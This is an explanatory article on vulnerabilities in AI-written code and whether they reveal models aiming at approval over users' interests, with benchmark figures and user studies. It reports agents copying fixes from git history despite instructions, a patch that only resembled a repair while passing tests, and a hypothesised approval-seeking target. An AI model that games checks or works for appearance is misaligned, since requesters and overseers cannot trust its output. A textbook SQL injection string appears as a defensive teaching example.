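# Hidden security flaws in AI-written code as evidence of what models aim at

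## What a hidden security flaw is and what it might show about a model

AI coding assistants write software from requests in ordinary language. They use a large language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Some of the code they write contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not permit. The requester is the person who asks for the code and decides whether to accept it. A hidden flaw is a vulnerability that the requester would not notice with the checks they are likely to make.

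Hidden security flaws are a practical problem for anyone who runs software, and they also bear on AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems do what people want and need from them. Suppose a model delivers code that looks finished but is unsafe. The model may have been able to write a safe version, but learned in training to produce work that people accept, whether or not the work is good for them. It may instead be copying the habits of human programmers, it may lack the skill to write safe code, or it may be doing only what the requester asked. Which explanation is right matters outside security too, because people ask models for many kinds of work that they cannot check.

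### Coding assistants and their users

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces how coding tools developed. Early editors completed single words. From about 2018, TabNine and then GitHub Copilot, which had learned from public code, suggested whole functions. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people could ask for code in plain language. Agents such as Devin and Claude Code can read a whole project, edit its files, run commands and tests, and submit the result.

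The survey ranks these uses by what the human still approves. At the lowest level, a programmer approves every suggestion before it enters the file. In the middle, they approve sets of changes across several files, and near the top they approve only the finished result, which may be an application already running. The same product can be used at different levels, depending on how its user sets it up.

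The people who request code differ as much as the tools do. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting generated code with little inspection, and many people who now work this way cannot read code at all. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), which compares scripts from three AI platforms, argues that the people most likely to rely on these tools are the least likely to recognise a vulnerability. Because this claim is about users, experiments with people can settle it in a way that a comparison of scripts cannot.

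### How a vulnerability differs from an ordinary bug

Most bugs make a program do the wrong thing or leave out something it should do, so anyone who compares the output with what they wanted has a fair chance of finding them. In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) observed that security bugs tend to be different, because the program does what it should but also does something extra in the process. Their example is a media player that plays every file correctly but writes an unencrypted copy to the disk in order to do so. Testers who look for missing or wrong output can miss such a bug because the output is correct.

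### A patient search, written two ways

Take a small clinic whose owner asks an assistant for a function that finds a doctor's patients by surname. The records sit in a database that accepts commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The assistant might write this, in Python:

```python
def find_patients(db, doctor, surname):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE doctor = '" + doctor +
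             "' AND surname = '" + surname + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function builds its command by pasting whatever the user typed between two quotation marks. If Dr Khan signs in and types Smith, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE doctor = 'khan' AND surname = 'Smith'
```

It returns Dr Khan's patients named Smith, as it should. Now someone using the same account types `Smith' OR 'a'='a` into the box. The quotation mark after Smith ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

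```sql
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE doctor = 'khan' AND surname = 'Smith' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR. A record therefore matches if it belongs to Dr Khan and has the surname Smith, or if the letter a equals the letter a. The second condition is always true, so the search returns every patient of every doctor in the clinic.

Programmers call this SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, and MITRE's *CWE-89* works through an attack of the same form. In a login form, an attacker can use it to sign in as another user without knowing the password. On database servers that accept several commands at once, an attacker can add one that deletes the records.

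The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
def find_patients(db, doctor, surname):
    query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE doctor = ? AND surname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (doctor, surname)).fetchall()
```

This is a parameterised query. The question marks are placeholders, and the program supplies the values separately from the command, so nothing a user types can become part of the command. Given the crafted input, the database looks for a patient whose surname is exactly `Smith' OR 'a'='a`. It finds nobody and returns an empty list. The Python documentation teaches this form and puts the comment "Never do this" above an example of the other form.

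The clinic's owner will probably try the search with a few surnames she knows, and perhaps with one that is not in the records. Both versions will give her the same results. They behave differently only when the input contains a single quotation mark, which can happen innocently when she searches for a patient called O'Reilly. The version that pastes the name into the query stops with an error, while the parameterised version finds him. Ordinary use can therefore expose the flaw, but only as a crash on apostrophes, and she could report the crash and get it patched without ever learning that a stranger could have read the whole table.

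A programmer who knows SQL would spot the problem in the first version immediately. How hidden a flaw is therefore depends on who or what checks the code. The visibility of a flaw is the probability that a given checker (a reader, a test suite, a scanner) detects it before the requester accepts the code. The same flaw can have a visibility near zero for the clinic's owner and near one for a security engineer.

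Automated checkers differ in the same way. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, repair insecure programs. One program built an operating system command from outside text, a flaw similar to the one in the clinic's query. The agent's repair added a check on the text's length, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call in place. The repaired program passed the functional tests because they included only harmless inputs. Static analysis, which searches code for flaws without running it, flagged the call, and a human reviewer confirmed the flaw.

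Livshits (2026) points out in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that many practical attacks use paths through a program that are rare in normal operation, such as its handling of errors or odd file formats. So even if a determined checker finds no attack, that is weak evidence that none exists.

### How training could produce either version

Developers do not publish full details of how they train the models behind coding assistants, but they typically use some mix of three kinds of training. Each is relevant to the clinic's query in a different way.

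In one stage of training, the model receives text, much of it code that people have published, and predicts the next piece. This stage adjusts the model to make the piece that actually came next more probable. If the original programmer pasted user input into a query, that code counts as the right answer, and only the surrounding text can mark it as a mistake.

*Preference training.* The model writes several answers to one request, and a human or automated judge says which is better. Developers commonly train a second model to predict the judge's choices, then adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge who only tries the two patient searches with ordinary surnames has no reason to prefer either, but one who reads SQL has a reason to choose between them.

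In reinforcement learning on tests, the model writes a program, a computer runs tests on it, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. Nobody judges the code at this stage, though somebody had to choose the tests. If every test uses an ordinary surname, the two versions earn the same reward, but their rewards would differ if even one test used a crafted surname.

### Instructions, approval and interests

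A model's target is whatever best describes what its behaviour is directed at. Having a target in this sense does not imply consciousness or a secret plan. A thermostat has one, which can be found by opening a window and watching how the heating responds. Similarly, one can investigate a model's target by changing the request, or the person who will check the work, and seeing how the code changes.

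A model with an **instruction target** does what the request literally says and no more. The clinic's owner asked for a search by surname, and both versions are searches by surname. The request gives no reason to choose between them, so something else settles the choice, such as which form comes up more often in the training data. Had she added that the search must withstand attacks, the model would use placeholders. (A pedant could object that her request already covers every possible input, and that a search which returns Jones to someone who typed a trick string has disobeyed it. The term as used here follows the looser, everyday reading, on which she named a function and said nothing about people who try to break it.)

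A model with an **approval target** produces what the requester or grader (a person or a set of tests) will accept, whether or not it serves them. The owner will try some surnames and be satisfied, so this target gives the model no reason to use placeholders either. It would give one if the request came from a security engineer or mentioned that a scanner would run before release. The model would put care into what the requester or grader notices, such as tidy formatting and a confident explanation, and its code would be safer when flaws were easier to see.

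A model with an **interest target** aims to produce what serves the requester, even when they did not state a need and cannot check whether it was met. The owner needs her patients' records to stay private whether or not she says so. A model with this target would use placeholders without being asked, both for her and for the security engineer. If it could not write the safe version, it would tell her what was still unsafe.

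When the owner makes only a plain request, the pasted-in query fits both an instruction target and an approval target, so the flaw alone cannot show which one the model has. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two. Jha and colleagues attribute accidental flaws to a training objective that rewards code that runs and meets the literal request, which fits an instruction target. A few lines later they describe models as optimising for "apparent" completion of the task, which fits an approval target. Their survey makes both claims without an experiment that would distinguish them.

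Developers sometimes publish the target they intend. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes in detail the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and it says the document plays a crucial part in their training. Such a document is evidence of what the developer is trying to achieve, but only the model's output can show what the model does with the clinic's request.

### Imitation and capability limits

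Two further explanations need no target of this kind.

Imitation means continuing a text the way similar texts in the training data continue, including any flaws. If most published functions that resemble the clinic's search paste the surname into the query, an imitating model will paste it too. On this account, neither the owner's wishes nor the likelihood that she will notice the flaw affects what the model writes.

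A model has a capability limit if it can't write the secure version even when the requester clearly asks for it. Placeholders are simple, but many other defences are easy to implement incompletely. MITRE warns that programmers who neutralise special characters by hand, or who block a list of suspicious inputs, can leave a query open to attack. Moving the query into a procedure stored in the database can also fail. A model that gets one of these defences wrong has written insecure code while trying to write secure code.

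A single piece of code often fits more than one explanation. The length check that Bai and colleagues describe could be a sincere but incompetent repair, if those words apply to a model, or a change that merely resembles a repair, and the patch would look the same in both cases. Explanations can also combine. A model might learn the flaw by imitation in the first stage of training, and preference training might then leave it in place because no judge noticed it.

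### The argument under examination

The case for reading hidden flaws as a sign of an approval target runs as follows.

1. Coding assistants often write vulnerable code.
2. Requesters seldom notice the vulnerabilities.
3. The model could have written the secure version.
4. Nothing else, such as imitation or an instruction target, explains the pattern.
5. Therefore the model aims at the requester's approval and not at the requester's interests.

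This is an inference to the best explanation. The premises are meant to leave the conclusion as the only good account of the facts, but they do not entail it as a proof would. The second premise is needed because a model that aimed at approval would have reason to avoid flaws that requesters catch. "Could have" in the third premise means that the same model writes the secure version when someone clearly asks for it, which would rule out a capability limit. The fourth premise has to address every remaining rival explanation, including combinations of them.

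Researchers have spent several years gathering evidence on the first three premises. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites studies that found that Copilot produced vulnerable completions, that programmers trusted insecure code they had written with an assistant's help, and that ChatGPT could recognise vulnerabilities yet often produced code open to attack. The fourth premise needs different evidence, from experiments that vary the prompt, the training or the requester while keeping the task the same. The following sections test each premise in turn.

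## How often AI-written code is insecure

The argument's first premise is that coding assistants often write vulnerable code. Since 2021, researchers have measured the share of vulnerable code at anywhere from under 30% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which tasks they chose, how they looked for flaws, and whether they counted programs that did not work.

### Scanning the code or attacking it

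A static analysis tool, or scanner, searches code for patterns that its makers associate with weaknesses. In the clinic's patient search, it would trace the surname from the search box to the database command and report that nothing along the way made it safe. Scanning takes little effort and works on code that can't be run yet, so researchers can check thousands of programs.

Scanners can report safe code and miss real flaws. If another file in the clinic's program already rejected any surname or doctor's name containing anything but letters, the pasted-in query would be harmless, but a scanner that did not take that check into account would still report it. If the model had instead used placeholders but left out the condition that limits the search to the signed-in doctor, any doctor could read the records of every other doctor's patients. A scanner would probably miss this flaw, because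 the code contains no suspicious pattern and the scanner has no information about which patients each doctor is allowed to see.

An exploit test runs the code and tries an attack on it. For the clinic, a tester would fill a database with the patients of two doctors, log in as Dr Khan and enter the crafted surname. If the other doctor's patients come back, the flaw is real. Rates from exploit tests tend to be too low because a test finds only the attack that somebody thought to write, and code that passes may still be vulnerable to a different one. A badly written test can also fail safe code if it depends on some detail of one programmer's solution.

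The first widely known measurement, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), relied mainly on scanning code for vulnerabilities. It gave GitHub Copilot 89 unfinished programs that would become vulnerable if completed carelessly. About 40% of the completed programs had a vulnerability. The paper did not test whether the programs did their job, so a model could score well by writing code that did too little to be vulnerable.

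Later benchmarks therefore test whether code is secure as well as whether it works. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines 28 kinds of web application with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. In each task, a model writes the server side of an application. Automated tests then check that it works, and scripts written by security experts attack it. In early 2025 the best model produced code that was both correct and secure on little more than a third of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

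### Counting only code that works

Three rates are easy to confuse. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks. The model writes working code for *F* of them, and *S* of those working solutions also pass the security tests.

- The functional pass rate is *F/N*.
- The secure-pass rate is *S/N*.
- The secure share of working code is *S/F*.

The third rate describes the position of a requester who accepts code as soon as it passes the functional tests.

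Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark SusVibes, described in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, from vulnerabilities that real programmers had written and later repaired. They collected more than 20,000 repairs to open-source software and kept those in Python projects where the programmers had changed the tests along with the code. For each one, they went back to the version just before the repair and had an AI agent remove the vulnerable feature. A second agent then wrote a request for that feature that described what it should do without mentioning the security problem. This produced 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types.

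The agent has to write the missing feature inside the original project, which has 236,000 lines of code on average. Its code is then run against the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the repair. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. They also checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on one specific solution.

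One task comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent has to write the function that checks a password against the stored record. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the safe version performs a fake check so that the reply takes about as long as for any other account. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a version that returns immediately for these accounts. The function correctly refuses the login, but an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist. An ordinary functional test would not detect a difference of a few milliseconds.

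The same agent and model produced working code on 57.0% of the tasks and working, secure code on 11.8%. Out of 186 tasks, that is 106 and 22. The secure share of working code is therefore 22/106, or about 21%, and the other 79% of the working solutions were vulnerable. (It would be wrong to subtract 11.8% from 100% and call 88% of the code vulnerable, because on 80 tasks the agent did not produce working code at all.)

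Zhao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent and model. Secure-pass rates ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%, and between 59% and 86% of the working code each combination produced was vulnerable.

A weak model can have a high secure share without being more careful, because it may complete only the easy tasks, which have simpler security problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the models on the tasks that all of them had solved. Among these models, greater skill at writing working code did not bring greater security. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest functional scores in most of the comparisons, had the highest secure share on the shared tasks, at 30.4%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, completed many more tasks overall but reached only 21.4% on the shared ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 18.3%.

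### Telling the agent what to avoid

The agents in these runs had already received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger kinds of help with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent received the full list of weakness types in the benchmark, picked those that seemed relevant to the task, and wrote the code. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved.

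| Security guidance | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent selects likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Naming the weakness raised the secure-pass rate by 3.3 points, or about six tasks. Both kinds of help made working code safer, but some solutions that had been correct and secure under the general reminder stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest the agent may have focused on security and neglected other requirements.

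When the agent had to select the weaknesses itself, it chose about seven types per task, although a typical task involves only one. Its lists still included only 67% of the relevant types when the finished code was secure, and 56% when the code worked but was vulnerable.

These results make it unlikely, at least for this model, that most of the flaws arose because the requests didn't mention security. A capability limit fits the results better, since most of the working code stayed vulnerable even after the researchers named the problem. But Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, so its limits are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

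### Newer agents on the same tasks

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs newer agents on the SusVibes tasks and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. The company has a commercial interest in the results. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) shows the scores on the same page as an advertisement for a product meant to supply the security that coding agents lack.

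There are still some reasons to take the figures seriously. The tasks and tests come from university researchers, and Endor Labs began by repeating four of the researchers' runs on an earlier, 200-task version of the benchmark. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports secure-pass rates of 4.5% to 7.5% for the repeated runs, compared with 4.5% to 10.5% in the originals. Endor Labs also instructs each agent to follow security best practices, but does not reveal that the task is based on a known vulnerability.

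In April 2026 the best agent in the league had a secure-pass rate of 17.3%, and Compagna concluded that agents were getting better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. That conclusion no longer holds. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives these results, which include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both released in September.

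| Agent and model | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Fable 5.1 wrote working code on 156 tasks, but 89 of those patches (57%) still contained the flaw. That is much lower than 79%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because Endor Labs uses a slightly different set of tasks and removes suspected cheating from the scores.

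Haynes notes that the two newest models come from different companies but have secure shares within 1.4 points of each other. He takes this as a hint that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in one model's weaknesses. Opus 5's share is close to both, which is consistent with his reading. But similar totals are weak evidence for it, since two models can each have security flaws in about 57% of their working patches but on different tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes three tasks that Fable 5.1 solved securely and no other combination did, so the failures do not overlap completely.

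One of the three involves a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The old version removed dangerous tags first and then converted unusual characters to their standard forms. An attacker could write a tag with the wide angle brackets used in East Asian typesetting. The library would treat it as harmless text and then convert the brackets to ordinary ones, which produced a working tag. Fable 5.1 rewrote the function, which was about 300 lines long, to do the conversion first. It also removed control characters that an attacker might use to hide a command, which the official patch had not done. The two patches had little text in common, so Fable 5.1's probably did not come from memory.

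A score also depends on the software around the model, which controls what files and tools the model can use and how it works through a task. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a secure-pass rate for Fable 5 of 29% in the Cursor editor and 19.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent. The difference of about nine points is larger than the gap between most neighbouring models in the league, so a rate measured in one product may not hold for the same model in another.

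### Fixes the models had already seen

SusVibes uses public projects, and the repaired code for each task has often been online for years. A model's training data may include this code, in which case the model can reproduce the secure version without identifying the flaw in the vulnerable one.

The project files in the benchmark include the git history, which records every past change and therefore contains the original code. Some agents took their solutions from it. Endor Labs found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks. Compagna says that agents did this despite explicit instructions not to look there. Endor Labs then strengthened the instructions and began to search the agents' logs for signs of copying.

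By June, recall from training data had become the larger problem. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) classifies 137 of 182 confirmed cases as recall, and some are hard to explain any other way. In a task from the website system Plone, the model's patch contained word-for-word comments from the official fix, which the task had not mentioned. In other cases, models wrote the official catalogue numbers of vulnerabilities that nobody had told them about.

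Endor Labs counts each confirmed case of a recalled solution as a failure, which changes the ranking. When these cases are counted as passes, Opus 5 has a secure-pass rate of 46.4% and Fable 5.1 has 41.3%. When they are counted as failures, Opus 5 falls to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 to 37.4%. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports no confirmed cases for Astra, so its 34.1% needs no correction. This may be partly because Codex restricts which files and commands the agent can use, although that would not stop a model from remembering a fix.

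Counting recalled solutions as failures is probably too harsh. A model that remembered a fix might have been able to write a secure version without it, but the run can't show whether it could. If the checks caught every recalled solution, Opus 5's rate on unfamiliar code of the same difficulty would be between 32.4% and 46.4%. If they missed some, the rate could be below 32.4%. A language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case, and Endor Labs does not say how often that model is wrong.

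The June audit also found errors in the scoring. The old method counted a patch as secure if its number of failed tests stayed within an allowance for expected failures. In one task from Pillow, an image-processing library, a patch failed the only security test but still counted as secure because its total was within the allowance. Some secure patches were also counted as insecure. The errors affected only a few cases, but there were so few secure solutions that a few cases could change an agent's rank.

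### Veracode's flat average

The figures the press cites most often come from Veracode, another company that sells security testing. Veracode gives models 80 short coding tasks and scans the results with static analysis. Its first report, in July 2025, found that 55% of the code was secure. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) again gives about 55%, and its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in the latter, at 68%.

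Veracode's 56% pass rate does not contradict the 21% secure share in SusVibes, because the two tests differ. For correctness, Veracode checks only syntax, a much weaker condition than passing functional tests, so its percentages are not secure-pass rates in the sense used above. The models it tested also received no security-specific guidance, according to Veracode (2026), whereas the SusVibes agents had at least a general reminder.

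The average depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because pass rates varied widely between types of flaw. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, the flaw in the clinic's query, and 87% of those on cryptographic algorithms. They passed only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a page to run their code in another visitor's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker writes false entries into a program's records.

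Some models have improved even though the average has stayed flat. The average covers more than 100 models, many of them small or old, across four rounds of testing, and weights each equally regardless of how many people use it. The best models have scored well above it since at least October 2025, when Veracode (2025) measured 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. Both scores are higher than the top score in the 2026 report. By this measure, the best models also seem to have stopped improving after one large gain.

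That jump may be related to reasoning, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini are reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they answer. GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, scored 52%, according to MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. The difference is smaller across all the models in the 2026 report, at 56% for reasoning models and 51% for the rest. Specialised coding models did no better than general ones, and large models scored only two points higher than medium and small ones. The comparison within the GPT-5 family suggests that reasoning helps, but OpenAI may have trained the versions differently in other ways, and reasoning models from other companies did not show the same jump.

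After the report, Veracode tested one more model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 70% in August 2026 (*GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*). It scored 85% in Python, up from 70% for GPT-5.5, while JavaScript stayed the same and Java and C# did not improve. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so a second run might change the score by as much as the overall improvement of two points. If the tasks are divided evenly among the four languages, the Python gain is three tasks.

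Veracode and Endor Labs both gain when companies believe they need to check AI-written code. This affects how they present their results. The published evidence supports both "the average has not moved" and "the best agents doubled their score in five months", but the first is a better advertisement for a scanner. The incentive does not make their measurements wrong, and both companies have published results that favour particular models.

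### Comparisons with human programmers

The rate at which models write insecure code is more informative when compared with the rate for human programmers. If programmers would write the same flaws in the same places, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation for the models' flaws, and there is less need to assume a special tendency to please the requester.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) tried to compare Copilot with human programmers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They took 153 vulnerabilities that programmers had introduced into C and C++ projects, deleted the faulty code, and let Copilot continue from where it had begun. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code in about 33% of cases and the repaired code in about 25%. In the rest it wrote different code, which may or may not have been safe. They concluded that Copilot was not as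 bad as human developers.

The study's design makes that conclusion almost unavoidable. The 153 examples were chosen because human programmers had failed on them, so Copilot could match the humans only by failing every time. Another group of competent programmers, given the same unfinished files, would also have avoided some of the mistakes, since some came from haste or bad luck.

SusVibes has the same limitation. Somebody first got each of its tasks wrong, so the original programmers have a secure-pass rate of zero by construction, and even the weakest combination's 3.8% looks like an improvement on them. That comparison is misleading, because the benchmark measures how agents do on tasks with a known trap, not how often a new programmer would fall into it.

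*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) argues that earlier benchmarks do not reproduce the situations in which programmers introduce vulnerabilities, so they do not allow a fair comparison. Its 105 tasks in C and C++ put the agent at the point where the programmer introduced the flaw, so the two have more similar jobs. But the benchmark includes only occasions when the programmer failed, so it cannot give a human failure rate either. To get one, researchers would have to choose the tasks before anyone had attempted them, give them to programmers and agents under the same conditions, and run the same security tests on both sets of code.

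### What the percentages apply to

None of these benchmarks samples ordinary programming work. Their authors look for tasks where a mistake has security consequences, because a request to change the colour of a button would tell them very little. So it would be a mistake to conclude from SusVibes that 79% of AI-written code is vulnerable, or from Veracode that 44% is. If one feature request in twenty carried a risk like those in SusVibes, and agents wrote vulnerable code for 79% of these when the code worked, such flaws would affect about 4% of working features. (The one in twenty is invented for the example.)

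The figures are probably too low in another respect. SusVibes runs an average of 3.5 security tests per task, and these check for the flaw that programmers repaired in the original project. An agent that avoids this flaw but introduces a different one still passes. The rates also weight all flaws equally, so a timing difference that reveals usernames counts as much as a query that exposes all of a clinic's patient records.

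The selection of risky tasks matters less for the argument about what models aim at than for a company estimating its exposure. The first premise is that models often write vulnerable code when the task gives them the chance, and they do. Even the best agent of September 2026 left the known flaw in more than half of its working patches. Those patches had passed the project's functional tests, so a requester who relies on such tests would have accepted them.

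## What requesters notice and how confident they are

The argument's second premise is that requesters seldom notice the vulnerabilities in the code they accept. People who discuss the evidence for it often run together three claims:

- People who work with an assistant write less secure code than people who work without one.
- People who work with an assistant are more confident that their code is secure.
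- People can't see the flaws in AI-written code even when they look for them.

None of these findings quite establishes the premise, which is only that people miss the flaws when they check code as they usually do. Someone who submits insecure code may not have looked at it closely, and an overconfident programmer may still find the flaw if a colleague asks them to check. Evidence that people miss flaws while looking for them would support the premise most directly, but there is very little of it.

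### Five security tasks

The best-known experiment is from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023, first released in 2022). They recruited students at two US universities and some professional programmers from four companies. Two thirds of the 47 people in the final analysis were undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 33 of the 47 an AI assistant and used the other 14 as a control group. The assistant was a text box connected to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and participants could copy its answers into their programs. Both groups could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems were related to security.

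Two raters then judged whether each answer worked and whether it was secure. The table gives the share of answers in which they found no security mistake.

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant | Typical mistake with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | A cipher that is trivial to break |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | An unsafe source of random numbers |
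| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | Links that lead outside the folder |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | SQL injection |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | Numbers too large for the program to store |

The group with the assistant did worse on four tasks. Results on the C task were mixed, and some of that group's secure answers solved an easier problem, such as printing the number without returning it.

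The database task resembles the clinic's patient search, and Codex often pasted the values into the command, as in the unsafe version of that search. According to the paper's text, 36% of the people with the assistant submitted code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group, or one person in 14. The paper's table of results lists 21% for the control group, or three people. The paper reports a p-value of 0.041, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the assistant had no effect. That p-value is consistent with one person in the control group having submitted vulnerable code. With three, it would be about 0.3, which is no evidence of an effect.

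Perry and colleagues also analyzed the five tasks together, controlling for programming experience, student status and security classes. The odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they analyzed each task separately in the same way and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant had no significant effect on any of them. The experiment suggests that the assistant made code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than readers might assume from how often it is cited.

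### Confidence and prompting

Perry and colleagues measured confidence by asking participants how much they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". On every task, the group with the AI assistant gave a higher average rating. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

Participants with the assistant also rated how far they trusted it to produce secure code. People who submitted insecure answers trusted it more. On the folder task, their average rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for people whose answers were secure. The gap was wider on the signing task, but only one person with the assistant solved that task securely. People may have accepted bad code because they trusted the assistant, or those who knew about security may have been both more suspicious of it and better at the task. On the database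 task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs directly, compared with 7% for those with experience.

Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task, and only 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety. Prompts that led to secure answers often included a function's first line, with its name and inputs, or smaller functions for the model to build on. Participants who kept feeding the assistant's last answer back to it did worse. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, so the participants who submitted them had usually done much of the work themselves.

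One participant had 44 years of programming experience but had never taken a security class. The assistant gave him message-signing code with one line missing. He worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it when it passed. These careful checks could not reveal that the code was insecure.

### A shopping list in C

A second early experiment found a much smaller effect on security. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 people, nearly all of them computing students, two weeks to write the functions of a shopping-list program in C. Half of them saw suggestions from a smaller and faster Codex model appear in grey as they typed.

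Scanners had produced too many false alarms and missed too many flaws, so three of the researchers read every submission together, which took 66 person-hours. They counted a flaw as severe if it was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a runnable program, averaged 2.21 severe flaws with the assistant and 2.09 without it, but the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line of code.

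Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the control group's, not whether the two rates were equal. They borrowed the 10% margin from medical trials. The result was significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

They also traced where the assisted group's flaws came from. Students wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the accepted suggestions were about as flawed, line for line, as the students' own work. One accepted suggestion copied an item's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking the name's length. It passed the basic tests, but an attacker could have entered a very long name and overwritten adjacent memory.

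The choice of task probably explains much of the difference from Perry and colleagues' result. Three of their tasks depended on choosing a safe method, such as a sound encryption library or placeholders in a query, and Codex often chose a bad one. The shopping list task required many small memory checks, which both the students and the model left out. The control group already averaged two severe flaws per function, so code written with the assistant was unlikely to look much worse by comparison.

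The choice of language may also help explain the difference in results, since Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in C either. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, 2023) found no effect on the easier of two problems, both in C, and possible benefits overall. Differences between the participants explain less, because both groups were mainly students. The form of the assistant may matter too, because it is easier to accept a complete answer from a text box without reading it than a few grey lines at a time.

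Both experiments used models that came before ChatGPT. Perry and colleagues note that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with an additional step based on human comparisons, a form of preference training. If Codex had no such step, people became overconfident about code from a model that nobody had trained to win their approval.

### Studies with newer assistants

More recent experiments have not found that assistants make code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 developers through a freelancing website. The participants built part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI, and the researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security. The researchers scored the code from 0 to 5 for avoiding common vulnerabilities and storing passwords safely. Scores did not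 differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote safer code. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the study may have missed a small one.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write Java code to set up an encrypted connection and to get permission to read a user's Gmail account. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make it significantly more secure. The researchers had said they would assess security, yet only two participants mentioned it in their prompts. Many participants did not recognise that their finished code was insecure.

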